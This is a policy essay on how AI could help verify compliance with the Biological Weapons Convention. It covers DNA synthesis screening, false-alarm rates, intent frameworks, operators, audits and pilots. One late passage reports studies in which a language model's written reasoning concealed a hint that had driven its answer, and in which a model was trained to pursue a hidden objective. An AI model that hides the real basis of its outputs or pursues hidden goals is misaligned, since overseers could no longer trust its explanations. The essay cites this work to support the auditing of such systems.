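Delay is another difficulty. Syria asked for an investigation in March 2013, but the team did not reach Damascus until August, after months of argument over access. In that time, patients infected with a biological agent would have recovered or died, and hospitals would have cleaned their wards. The team's mandate was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, not who had. If a future team had the same mandate, another body or individual governments would have to take up its findings about the source.

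All this happens late, because there is nothing to sequence until an organism has escaped or somebody has used or sampled it. Under the mechanism, the UN has no right to sample a laboratory merely because it looks suspicious.

### Screening orders for DNA

Screening takes place earlier, before the DNA is made. A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the same technology could produce a pathogen. By the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software for companies to use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, later adopted a common screening protocol for its members.

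Nucleic acid synthesis screening covers both the customer and the order. The supplier checks that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a plausible reason for the purchase. US health department guidance, explained in ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, also recommends that everyone involved keep records of any transfer of a sequence of concern, which is a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

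Software compares each DNA order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If it finds a close match, a biologist looks at what the sequence does and may ask the customer about it. Most matches have a lawful explanation. A vaccine researcher may need one gene from a dangerous virus, and pathogens share many of their genes with harmless relatives.

Comparison is less informative when an order resembles nothing in the database, but AI models of proteins can help. The software first translates the DNA into the protein it would produce. A model trained on millions of proteins then converts this protein into a set of numbers, arranged so that proteins with similar structures or functions have similar numbers. If the numbers for an unfamiliar protein are close to those for known toxins, the software sends the order to an expert. The similarity only predicts what the protein does, so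 a laboratory test may be needed to confirm it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has warned that existing tools could miss dangerous sequences designed by AI.

### The policy of 5 November 2026

Trump had wanted the screening rules by August 2025, but the White House did not issue the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening until 5 November 2026. It replaced a 2024 Biden administration framework under which suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance. Under the new policy, NIST sets the standards and checks screening tools against them, and the health department, working with the agriculture department, publishes a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

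Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from these "Adherent Suppliers". NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA) through a screening tool that NIST has verified
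- verify who its customers are
- report suspicious orders that it cannot resolve to the federal authorities
- keep its records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, even if only one researcher was responsible. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027.

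Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and regarded screening as one measure among many. 王 (2026) relayed both reactions from the journal *Science* in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

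The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies, and a future administration could revise it without Congress's approval. NTI wants Congress to pass a law that covers every supplier, and two bipartisan bills would move toward that. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of AI tools that design sequences.

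### Does screening have anything to do with state compliance?

Screening DNA orders is close to useless for catching a government that is breaking the ban on biological weapons. A state with a weapons programme can make its own DNA or tell its domestic suppliers what to do. It may not need synthetic DNA at all, since the Soviet Union and Iraq built their programmes on organisms from nature and culture collections.

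The better argument rests on Article IV, which requires each party to prevent biological weapons activity on its territory. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin. Japan's government had no weapons programme of its own, but it failed to notice the cult's. Screening is a practical way to make such projects harder, so a government that requires it can cite the rule as evidence that it takes Article IV seriously.

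That evidence is also fairly easy to check. Software could compare a state's answers on form E of the CBMs with its laws and with suppliers' public statements. It could report, for example, that a country requires screening but has appointed nobody to enforce it. However, Article IV does not mention screening, and the parties have never agreed that the article requires it. A country would therefore not be in breach merely because it lacked a screening law. It could also have an excellent law and still run a secret military programme.

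Screening could indirectly help detect state weapons programmes. If foreign companies refuse a suspicious order, a government has to make its own DNA, and the machines and chemicals it needs may show up in trade records. Suppliers' records could also help after an attack, because investigators who recovered an engineered organism could ask whether anyone had ordered part of its sequence. But the November policy creates records for American authorities, and companies regard their customers' designs as trade secrets. Foreign investigators would need an arrangement that let them question suppliers without seeing unrelated orders.

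Other governments may adopt similar rules whatever the outcome of the talks in Geneva. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could spread because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. Those suppliers would then screen their orders to stay on the US list, even if their governments had signed no agreement.

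## Why an AI alarm is not proof of a violation

Software that compares declarations, searches trade records or looks for engineered DNA produces a list of flagged cases. To conclude from a flag that a state broke the treaty, someone has to establish what the facility was doing and why. Even establishing what it was doing is hard, because weapons programmes are so rare that a very accurate system will still flag mostly innocent facilities.

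### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the world has 10,000 facilities that could make biological weapons, and five of them do. An AI system catches 90 per cent of the illicit facilities and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These numbers are invented, and a real system would probably do worse.

| | Facilities | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate | 9,995 | about 100 | about 9,895 |

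The system raises about 104 alarms, of which four or five are right, so only about 4 per cent of the alarms are correct. The rate is this low because the system wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate facilities, and there are 1,999 of those for every illicit one. People often find this surprising because they take a 1 per cent error rate to mean that 1 per cent of the alarms are wrong.

The general formula is Bayes' rule:

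chance that an alarm is right = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

In this formula, p is the share of facilities that are illicit (0.0005), d is the share of illicit facilities that the system catches (0.9), and f is the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate facilities that it wrongly flags (0.01). The share of flagged facilities that are illicit is then 0.00045 ÷ 0.010445, or about 0.043.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.045 per cent, or one false alarm per 2,200 legitimate facilities, for half the alarms to be correct. Raising the alarm threshold would lower the rate, but the system would then miss more illicit facilities.

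Nobody knows how many facilities are illicit. If there were 50, 31 per cent of the alarms would be correct. If there were one, fewer than 1 per cent would be, and if there were none, every alarm would be false. The system would raise roughly 100 alarms in each of the last two cases, so the operators could not tell from the number of alarms whether there was one illicit facility or none.

The figure of 10,000 facilities is reasonable. James Revill of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, counted some 17,000 institutions that published biology papers in 2022 (*How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, 2024). The AI's operators could reduce false alarms by monitoring only the highest-containment laboratories, of which a 2023 survey found 51 in operation. But *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and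 Naik, 2025) warns that a weapon could also come from a laboratory with less containment, or from a network of small ones.

The treaty binds states, so false alarms are a bigger problem for large countries. If a country has 500 legitimate facilities and the errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 99 per cent. The system would flag nearly every country with a big biotechnology industry each time it ran.

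Still, an alarm that is right 4 per cent of the time is useful. *Verifying the BWC* (Revill, 2023) reports that the negotiators of the failed protocol had in mind an organisation of about 250 people that would carry out about 100 visits and inspections a year. If it chose 104 of the 10,000 facilities at random each year, it could expect to reach an illicit one about once in twenty years. If it visited the 104 flagged facilities instead, it would reach four or five. This is a good answer to Mahley's complaint that inspectors would visit an almost random sample, but it doesn't address his other complaint, that they might find nothing once there.

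### What a second test adds

Suppose the operators run a second test on the 104 flagged facilities. It is as accurate as the first and independent of it, so a mistake by one test does not make a mistake by the other more likely. The second test flags 90 per cent of the 4.5 illicit facilities, or about four, and 1 per cent of the 100 innocent ones, or one. About 80 per cent of the facilities flagged by both tests are therefore illicit.

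The improvement is so large because each alarm multiplies the odds that a facility is illicit. An illicit facility is 90 times as likely as a legitimate one to set off the alarm (90 per cent ÷ 1 per cent), so each alarm raises the odds 90-fold. The odds start at 5 to 9,995. One alarm raises them to 450 to 9,995, and a second raises them to 40,500 to 9,995, or about 4 to 1.

However, a facility must now fail both tests, so the share of illicit facilities caught falls from 90 to 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). If the operators instead acted on an alarm from either test, they would catch 99 per cent of the illicit facilities, but they would have about 204 alarms to deal with, and only 2.4 per cent of those would be correct.

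This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but real sources rarely are. A legitimate vaccine plant that imports fermenters and hires microbiologists in the same year would probably set off both tests. An analyst who assumed independence would then be far too confident in a double alarm. If the second test wrongly flags half of the 100 innocent facilities instead of one of them, the chance that a double alarm is right falls from 80 per cent to about 7.5 per cent.

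Several documents may also come from the same source. Zakaria and Naik propose comparing the CBMs with reports to the World Health Organization and with reports under Resolution 1540, a UN Security Council resolution that requires states to keep terrorists from getting weapons of mass destruction. This would catch careless mistakes and spare governments from reporting the same thing twice. But according to Smith and colleagues, reports under the BWC and Resolution 1540 contain overlapping information from the same ministries. If a government lies consistently, its reports will agree. Zakaria and Naik would also use open-source information, some of which the government does not control.

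Two AI systems can make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on the same data or built them on the same language model.

Different kinds of evidence are more likely to be independent. For example, a customs clerk's typing error has no effect on a soil sample. But different kinds of evidence can still share an innocent cause, since a factory that makes anthrax vaccine will both buy growth medium and have traces of anthrax in its drains. *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025) cites a study by King's College London and VERTIC, a British verification organisation. The study found that laboratory forensics, remote sensing and open-source analysis can all strengthen monitoring, but that no single measure can ensure compliance. The VEREX experts reached much the same conclusion in 1993.

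### Why nobody can measure the error rates

The 90 per cent and 1 per cent in the example are invented, and the real rates would be almost impossible to measure. To find out what share of weapons programmes a system catches, its developers need programmes to test it on. Few states have ever been confirmed to have one, and most of those programmes ended decades ago.

The known programmes also had little in common. The Soviet one was enormous, while Iraq's was small and comparatively cheap. Revill notes that past programmes differed greatly in budgets, facilities and staff, and that a modern one could look different again. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) gives the example of factories that grow cells in disposable containers and can switch quickly from one product to another. It also quotes a former weapons inspector,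 Åke Sellström, who considers a small "garage"-type programme quite challenging to detect. Software trained on the Soviet programme might be useless for finding a programme that was this small or used such factories, even if it were very good at finding another like the Soviet one.

Suppose researchers nevertheless assembled good data on ten past programmes and the software detected nine. By the usual statistical standard, its detection rate could be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Even that range holds only if future programmes resemble the ten. If the developers had also used those ten to build the software, the test would show little more than its ability to identify programmes used to build it.

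The false-positive rate is hard to measure, even though there are many legitimate facilities to test. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.045 per cent, the developers would have to run the software on about 6,700 innocent facilities without a false alarm, and somebody would first have to establish that all of them were innocent. If one was secretly making weapons and the software flagged it, the developers would record a correct alarm as a mistake and might adjust the software to ignore such cases.

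A partial solution is for a team to invent a plausible weapons project, insert its purchases and job advertisements into real data, and see whether the software finds them. Governments could also rehearse visits, as they did before agreeing on inspections for chemical weapons. These exercises would expose bad software cheaply and are well worth running. However, they only measure how well the software finds programmes that its testers can imagine, and a government with a real programme will try to hide it in ways they have not imagined.

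Any official who gives a precise probability that a flagged facility is illicit is relying on several guesses. It would be more honest to give a range and say which assumptions matter most.

### The same work, two purposes

Even knowing exactly what a facility does may not settle whether its work is legal, because the treaty judges biological work by its purpose. A defence laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium and spray it inside a sealed chamber to find out whether a mask works. A weapons laboratory could run the same experiment to find out how well the bacterium survives in air, using the same equipment and possibly getting the same results.

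*Verifying and Demonstrating Compliance with the BTWC* (Hunger and Zmorzynska, 2011) argues that inspectors of biological sites have to clarify intent, not count equipment. In 1992 the Netherlands told the VEREX experts that nobody was naive enough to expect a notice board announcing a centre for biological weapons.

*The INTENT Framework*, which NTI published, is an attempt to get around this problem. Bijl and colleagues propose that assessors stop trying to prove intent and look instead at how a facility is run. They use four indicators:

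- **Technical risk:** whether the facility has dangerous agents without a good reason, or lacks the containment to handle them safely.
- **Executive oversight:** whether it has a biosafety committee, proper training and senior scientists who are accountable for the work.
- **Negligence:** whether it lacks safety plans, vetting of staff or assessments of research that others could misuse.
- **Transparency:** whether it hides its protocols, refuses audits or describes its aims vaguely.

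Assessors rate a facility on each indicator using four tiers and can average the results. Tier 1 means good practice. Tier 2 means the work is probably peaceful but the precautions are inconsistent. Tier 3 means there are unexplained activities or clear violations of safety and security norms. Tier 4 means there is strong circumstantial evidence of "deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence" and could justify a formal investigation. The framework assumes that missing safeguards can imply intent.

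### Testing the framework on a secret plant

The American project Bacchus is a good test case. In 1999 and 2000 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same without being noticed. The team made about a kilogram of a harmless bacterium similar to the one that causes anthrax. The New York Times revealed the project in September 2001, about six weeks after the United States had rejected the draft protocol, partly to protect its biodefence secrets. American officials said the work was defensive and legal.

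That is a plausible reading of Article I. But if American intelligence had found the same building in Iran, US officials would hardly have accepted that explanation without a visit.

The table gives one possible set of scores for the plant and, for comparison, for an imaginary, underfunded hospital laboratory that studies dangerous local diseases.

| Indicator | Secret plant | Hospital laboratory |
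|---|---|---|
| Technical risk | 1 (harmless bacterium) | 3 (dangerous agents, poor containment) |
| Executive oversight | 1 (official supervision) | 3 (no biosafety committee) |
| Negligence | 1 (assuming good safety plans) | 3 (no vetting of staff) |
| Transparency | 4 (secret) | 2 (publishes, but answers slowly) |
| Average | 1.75 | 2.75 |

The hospital's average score is considerably worse than the secret germ factory's. Assessors could avoid this by using each facility's worst score instead, but that would put every classified biodefence laboratory in tier 4.

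A more serious problem is that the plant's scores would be the same if its owners were practising for an attack. A well-run weapons programme also has reason to train and vet its staff and prevent leaks. The framework measures how carefully people work, which is weak evidence of their purpose. This limit shows in tier 4, which covers both misuse and negligence. Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that combining the two can blur the line between them.

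One advantage of the framework is that placing a laboratory in tier 3 or 4 does not directly accuse its government of making weapons, so the government can accept help without confessing to anything. A leak from a careless laboratory can also kill people whatever its owners intended, so the framework is a sensible way to decide which laboratories need attention or assistance. However, it fails as a test of compliance with Article I in the case where a test is needed most.

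Zakaria and Naik's proposal has a similar weakness. They would replace a yes-or-no verdict on each state with a scale that runs from "in compliance" through "in process of building compliance" to "purposeful non-compliance". The middle category is useful because it separates governments that need money and training from those that are hiding something. But someone still has to establish a state's purpose before placing it in the last category.

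Evidence from outside the laboratory can help show intent. Revill reproduces a list of signs, adapted from a British paper, that includes military doctrine or training for the use of biological weapons and repeated refusals to answer questions under Article V. Doctrine and training are much better evidence of intent than a missing biosafety committee, because a purely defensive programme does not need to teach soldiers how to spread disease. But they are kept secret, so an AI system is unlikely to find them in public data.

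### Is verification possible?

Some specialists conclude from this that nobody can verify the treaty. The United States took that position at the 1991 review conference, where its ambassador, Ronald Lehman, said that the convention was "not effectively verifiable" and that his government knew no way to make it so. Canada replied that verification was not "a yes-or-no, all-or-nothing proposition". After the VEREX report, delegations said in 20 of the 25 statements at the 1994 special conference that the experts had shown verification to be feasible. China said the technical means were still inadequate. Hunger and Zmorzynska think the apparent agreement owed much to the report's frequent use of "would" and "could".

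The pessimists are right if verification means showing that a state has no biological weapons programme. In the invented example, a facility that the system does not flag still has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being illicit, and a country with no flagged facilities could have a programme at an unlisted site. Hunger and Zmorzynska say that inspectors can verify non-compliance in extreme cases but can never verify compliance. At best, inspectors can report that they currently have no indication of a breach.

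A system can still be worth having without meeting this standard. It only has to make a cheater more likely to be noticed and show other governments where to ask questions. Revill accepts that no affordable and politically acceptable system could guarantee detection, but expects a combination of measures to give considerably greater confidence.

A modest chance of detection can add up over time. A programme with a 20 per cent chance of attracting a question each year has an 89 per cent chance of attracting at least one in ten years. This assumes that the years are independent, but a programme that was well hidden in its first year will probably be well hidden in its second. Even so, a government would have to keep worrying about new data, better software and new searches of old records.

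Being noticed may not be enough to deter a government, though. The Soviet programme continued for another decade after the United States raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk, whereas Iraq faced sanctions. Questions deter a government only if it would face consequences for refusing to answer, and software can't impose those consequences.

False alarms also do harm. Smith and colleagues warn that without shared standards for data and models, AI could amplify disagreements between states. A government that wanted to smear a rival could publish a list of the rival's flagged laboratories and leave out the 4 per cent figure.

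On balance, the more modest conclusion about what AI could do here is the better one, so long as governments match their response to the strength of the evidence. A 4 per cent chance that something is wrong justifies a polite written question, because asking does little harm, but it is far too low to justify a public accusation. Even if the chance were 80 per cent, one accusation in five would be false.

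There is no agreed probability at which a suspicion counts as a violation. Revill expects the evidence will often fall far short of proof "beyond reasonable doubt", and that states will have to make a political judgement using whatever else they know, including secret intelligence. Annett and Georgetown Security Studies Review say humans should make that judgement, but that works only if those humans know how often the AI's leads are wrong.

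## Who would run the system and what would make it trustworthy

Trump promised a system "that everyone can trust". That would have to include any government the system had just flagged and the rivals of the country that built it. The United States would have to take an alarm about one of its own defence laboratories as seriously as one about a laboratory in Russia. Lentzos argued in a statement to the UN in October 2025 that states must define what a verification mechanism is for before they design the tools.

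A government can trust a system because it trusts the operator or because it can check the results. Rival governments seldom trust each other's intelligence services, so they would mostly have to rely on checking, and what they could check depends on who runs the system.

### Three possible operators

| | US national system | International body | Several national systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data | US agencies | The states parties, by agreement | Each government for itself |
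| Who sees the results | The United States, then whoever it tells | All states parties | Each government, then whoever it tells |
| Who can inspect the model | US officials and the supplier | Experts the parties appoint, if the supplier allows it | Each government inspects its own |
| Who pays | The United States | All states parties | Each government |

The United States could build its own system fastest, since it needs nobody's permission to analyse public data. But other governments would see only the findings that Washington chose to share. Those findings could all be accurate and still be misleading as a whole, if the system had also flagged allies and the United States kept quiet about them. There is also an awkward precedent from February 2003, when Colin Powell, then secretary of state, showed the Security Council drawings of Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories. The Council could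 not question Curveball, the defector behind the story, and the laboratories did not exist.

Fluegel suggests a version that offers other countries more, in which the United States would supply American AI tools to poorer states parties for medical research and for preparing their CBMs. This would help the United States meet its cooperation obligations and promote American technology, which Fluegel thinks would appeal to Trump. However, if ministries send their documents to a model on an American company's servers, the company can change the model or cut off access, and the ministries may suspect that US intelligence is reading the documents. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that states may resist AI-based verification because of worries about espionage, control of their data and opaque algorithms. A model that each country could run on its own computers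 would remove much of the worry about espionage.

An international body would look more neutral, but the ISU's handful of officers could not run such a system. Ten analysts at an assumed $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, about three-quarters of the treaty's present budget, not counting computers. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues more generally that new mechanisms matter only if states have the resources, expertise and political support to use them. The parties would also have to agree on the data, and each could object to records that embarrassed it. Smith and colleagues add that the convention has no body or agreed procedure for assessing, contesting and acting on an AI system's findings.

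If several governments ran their own systems, no single government could quietly adjust the result. But agreement between systems that shared data or an underlying model would mean little, and disagreement would be hard to interpret. If China's system flagged a plant in Texas and the American one did not, the cause could be a translation error, a different threshold or an extra source of data. Officials could find out only if both sides disclosed what they had used. Many developing countries also lack the computing power and cybersecurity for such systems, as Smith and colleagues point out, so in practice a few rich states would be checking everybody else.

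*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, treats the balance of power between nations as one of the main problems in designing such institutions. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty handles this well. Its stations record tremors around the world, and its data centre in Vienna sends member states both the raw recordings and its own analysis. Each government can rerun the analysis with its own software and decides for itself whether a tremor was a nuclear test.

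A BWC version of the nuclear test-ban organisation in Vienna would keep a shared, dated collection of declarations and public records in Geneva and let any government run any model on it. States without their own system could rely on the shared analysis. This looks like the best of the arrangements because governments would have to take the least on trust. It would be expensive, though. The Vienna organisation spends more than $100 million a year, mostly on its stations. The evidence would also be harder to interpret, since the purchase of a fermenter is much more ambiguous than a seismic recording.

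### Six competencies and how to test them

In an article with James Giordano and Brendan Melley, Annett proposes six core competencies for AI-supported verification. The abstract does not list them, but it stresses several broader requirements, most of which are testable.

| Requirement | A possible test |
|---|---|
| A system built for the purpose | Give it and a general-purpose chatbot the same old declarations, and compare their errors |
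| Transparency | Ask an outsider to find the records behind each flag |
| Auditability | Pick 50 flags from six months ago, and see whether an outside team can reproduce them |
| Human oversight | Slip known false alarms into the reviewers' queue, and count how many they reject |
| Multilateral legitimacy | None in advance; see whether states keep taking part after an unwelcome flag |

The test of human oversight should include false alarms in the review queue, because people tend to accept what software recommends. But reviewers who find that only four alarms in a hundred are right may learn to reject nearly everything, so the queue should also contain invented cases that do deserve a question.

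The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation in the EU, lists other properties that developers of defence AI can measure. They include performance on familiar data and on slightly different data, the ability to recognise data unlike anything in training, and resistance to inputs altered to fool the system. For a program that reads CBMs, a typed form in English would be familiar and a crooked scan in Arabic slightly different. If the program is given a handwritten letter, it should report that it cannot read it reliably instead of guessing. The list also includes repeatability. If a program flags the same file on seven runs out of ten, nobody should write to a foreign government because of a single run.

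Somebody could also tamper with the system after it had passed every test. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* warns that people could modify the algorithms used to assess compliance, and so subvert both the treaty and the AI that monitors it. A simple check is for each government to record a hash of the approved model, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the model in use. This would reveal that the model had been changed, but not whether the approved model was already faulty.

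### From an alarm to a consultation

The Lake Institute, the imaginary laboratory that disappeared from its country's declaration, can serve as a detailed example of how Georgetown Security Studies Review's procedure might work, from notice to Article V consultation.

1. **Review.** An analyst opens the original PDFs, confirms that the institute is missing and looks for an innocent explanation. A second analyst does the same without seeing the software's score. If either finds a good explanation, the case ends there.
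2. **Notice.** A government writes privately to the country's contact point. Article V is about states consulting one another, so a government should take responsibility for the question even if an international body runs the software.
3. **Reasons.** The letter gives the page that listed the institute last year, the drop in publications and the advertisement for air filters. It also explains what would settle the matter, such as a building permit or the institute's new name.
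4. **Reply.** The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. BWC contact points often cannot compel other ministries to answer them, so 60 days would be more realistic.
5. **Second review.** Someone who did not write the letter assesses the reply. If the explanation holds up, that person corrects the data, so that the same alarm does not return next year, and informs everyone who saw the original flag.
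6. **Consultation.** If serious doubts remain, the government can ask for a formal consultative meeting. Under rules that the parties agreed in 1991, the meeting should take place within 60 days.

The human review comes first because a government that receives ten mistaken questions, however polite, will probably put little effort into answering the eleventh.

The procedure gives the accused state a fair hearing but does not guarantee a result. Both formal consultative meetings so far, on Cuba's complaint in 1997 and Russia's in 2022, ended without an agreed finding. A state can ignore the letter without penalty, though the sender can then tell other governments that it asked a specific question and got no answer. Lentzos recommends practising consultation and clarification before a permanent mechanism exists. Governments could do this with an invented case like the Lake Institute, so that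 no real state's reputation is at stake.

### Why a score is not enough

Suppose the letter said only that an AI system had given the Lake Institute a score of 0.93. The country's officials could not respond, because they would not know whether the problem was the missing entry, the publications or the filters. Other governments could not tell whether the alarm was justified or came from a translation error, and the developers could not trace any mistake. A guilty government would benefit most, since it could dismiss the score as propaganda without discussing the facts. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review predicts that states will reject such "black box" judgements.

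The most useful explanation an AI system can give for a flag is a list of the records behind it, because readers can check the records without trusting the model. Current models can link each statement to a page. The list can still mislead by omission, since the system might cite five genuine documents and overlook a sixth that explains them.

Developers can also remove one record at a time and rerun the system. If the flag disappears without the air-filter advertisement, the advertisement was decisive. This test shows what influenced the software, but a person still has to judge whether an order for air filters should count for so much.

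A model's own account of its reasoning is much weaker evidence. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models test questions with hints about the answer and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Similarly, if a model flagged a laboratory partly because of the country it was in, its explanation might mention only the air filters. Newer models may behave differently, so a government would need to test the one it was using.

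Auditors try to find such hidden influences. In another 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to work out what it was. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internal numbers and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers.

Foreign experts who can only question an American model are in the same position as the team that failed. A company would be reluctant to give them full access to its best model, which is its most valuable trade secret. The operators would therefore do better to choose an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, even if it were somewhat less capable. Reading declarations and matching names does not require the most powerful model. The model's developers should also publish what they trained it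 on, which many makers of open-weight models do not do.

Auditors also need standards to audit against. DiEuliis and colleagues call for standard metrics and for international norms on auditing and validating models. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization have set general standards for AI, but Smith and colleagues find that comparable principles for biosecurity and non-proliferation remain underdeveloped. Without shared standards, each government's auditors could apply their own test and reach the conclusion their government preferred.

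### Checking secrets without revealing them

Companies and defence laboratories would worry about what the system might disclose. The United States raised this objection to inspectors in 2001, but software can also expose secrets without anyone entering a building. Separate advertisements for a freezer, a filter and a virologist reveal little, but a system that combines them could show a competitor what a company plans to sell, or an enemy what a defence laboratory is preparing for. The operators would therefore have to restrict access to their results even if every source were public.

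More useful checks would need private data, such as production logs. Hashes offer a limited solution that already works. A laboratory keeps its monthly logs and deposits a hash of each one in Geneva. If another state later asks about March, the laboratory can show inspectors that month's log, and they can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it since the deposit. They cannot use the hash to confirm that the log was accurate when it was written.

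Zakaria and Naik would store such evidence on blockchains, shared records that are hard to alter unnoticed. Smith and colleagues point to prototypes for nuclear safeguards and for finding discrepancies in the chemical trade. They attribute the failure of TradeLens, Maersk and IBM's platform for shipping companies, partly to a lack of buy-in and incentives. A system for the BWC could easily fail for the same reason, because parties have less reason to join the more they have to hide.

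Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. Suppose three vaccine plants used 10, 14 and 6 tonnes of growth medium. Each plant splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two plants.

| | Number for A | Number for B | Number for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
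| Plant A | 17 | −9 | 2 | 10 |
| Plant B | −3 | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| Plant C | 8 | 4 | −6 | 6 |
| Published sum | 22 | 7 | 1 | 30 |

Each plant publishes only the sum of the numbers it holds. These sums add up to the correct total, 30 tonnes, without revealing what any one plant used. If the country had imported 45 tonnes, an analyst could ask what happened to the other 15, much as UNSCOM did in Iraq. The method is mature enough for routine work, and employers in Boston have used it since the mid-2010s to measure pay gaps without disclosing their payrolls. But a plant that secretly makes weapons can enter a false figure.

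SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders, is a working example from biology. It encrypts orders so that its operators cannot read the customer's design, and it hides the list of dangerous sequences from the customer. DNA suppliers in the United States, Europe and China have tried it on real orders.

Chemical weapons inspectors have used a simpler method for years. They can set their instruments to report only chemicals on an agreed list, so that a company's other secrets stay hidden. A DNA sequencer could do the same, but the BWC has no agreed list of organisms, so the parties would first have to agree on one.

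Running a large AI model on encrypted data is far less practical, because the calculations are so slow. The usual alternative is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that is meant to keep data secret even from the computer's owner. Cloud companies already sell this. But in October 2025, researchers in the United States showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. That risk may be acceptable in a guarded commercial data centre, but it is a serious flaw if the computer is in a country whose government wants to read the data or falsify the result.

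The mature techniques can verify narrow facts, such as whether a log has changed or how much a group of plants used. They cannot yet guarantee to both sides that an AI system searching a defence laboratory's files would reveal only violations.

### A one-year pilot

An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes starting with a voluntary one-year trial that would use CBMs and public data and involve no visits. The parties would add the machine-readable fields that the article recommends, and the ISU would modestly upgrade its website. The software would produce leads, and states would have a clear way to respond to them. The project would also pay for templates, translation and small grants so that poorer countries could take part on more equal terms.

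The article's other safeguards protect against misuse of the system. Testers would periodically attack it with false information or instructions meant to make it misbehave, and staff would check it at random times. The project would publish summaries for policymakers but not its code or models. Withholding the code and models is a mistake, because governments would have to take the operator's word for how the system worked. If the code has to stay private, experts from several states should at least be able to examine it.

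The proposed measures of success are more complete and consistent CBMs, the number of clarifying exchanges and how they end, the number of states taking part, and users' views on the system's burden and fairness. These are sensible to record, but some are hard to interpret. A system that raised more false alarms would produce more exchanges, so a better measure would be the share of questions that uncovered a real error or omission. CBMs might also improve because of the grants and translation rather than the AI. To find out what the AI contributed, the organisers could give every volunteer the money but only a randomly chosen half the software.

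One year is also short, because the pilot would cover only one round of CBMs. That is enough to find out whether the software can read them, but not whether governments that receive awkward questions report less the following year. A second year would show this at little extra cost.

Even a successful pilot would not show whether the system could detect cheating, since a government with a secret weapons programme is unlikely to volunteer. It would not test the use of private data from companies and defence laboratories, or what happens when inspectors ask to enter a building. It also would not show how a powerful state would respond to a well-founded question about its military, or whether its allies would support the question.

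Running trials before governments agree on a treaty has a good precedent. In 1976 an international group of scientists began working out how countries could exchange seismic data to detect nuclear tests. They held large trials in 1984 and 1991 and started another in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the test-ban treaty. By the time the treaty opened for signature in 1996, its members had years of experience with the data they would have to rely on.

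## How governments have responded and what they would have to agree

The seismic trials could begin with willing countries while diplomats were still arguing about the treaty. The United States could start an AI pilot for the BWC in the same way, but it would need the other parties' consent once the system involved new duties for them, cost them money or required inspections of their laboratories.

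### Who has to consent to what

| Step | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Search declarations and public data with AI | Nobody |
| Publish the results or accuse a country | Nobody |
| Supply software for writing CBMs | The country that receives it |
| Visit a laboratory | The host country |
| Make CBMs compulsory or add questions to them | The states parties, by consensus |
| Give the ISU analysts and the authority to use AI | The states parties, by consensus |
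| Create a duty to accept inspections | Each state that would be bound by it |

The United States could by itself publish an annual review of all the unrestricted CBMs, or accuse a country at any time. The review could list the gaps and show which public record contradicts which entry. But Russia or China could veto an international investigation in the Security Council.

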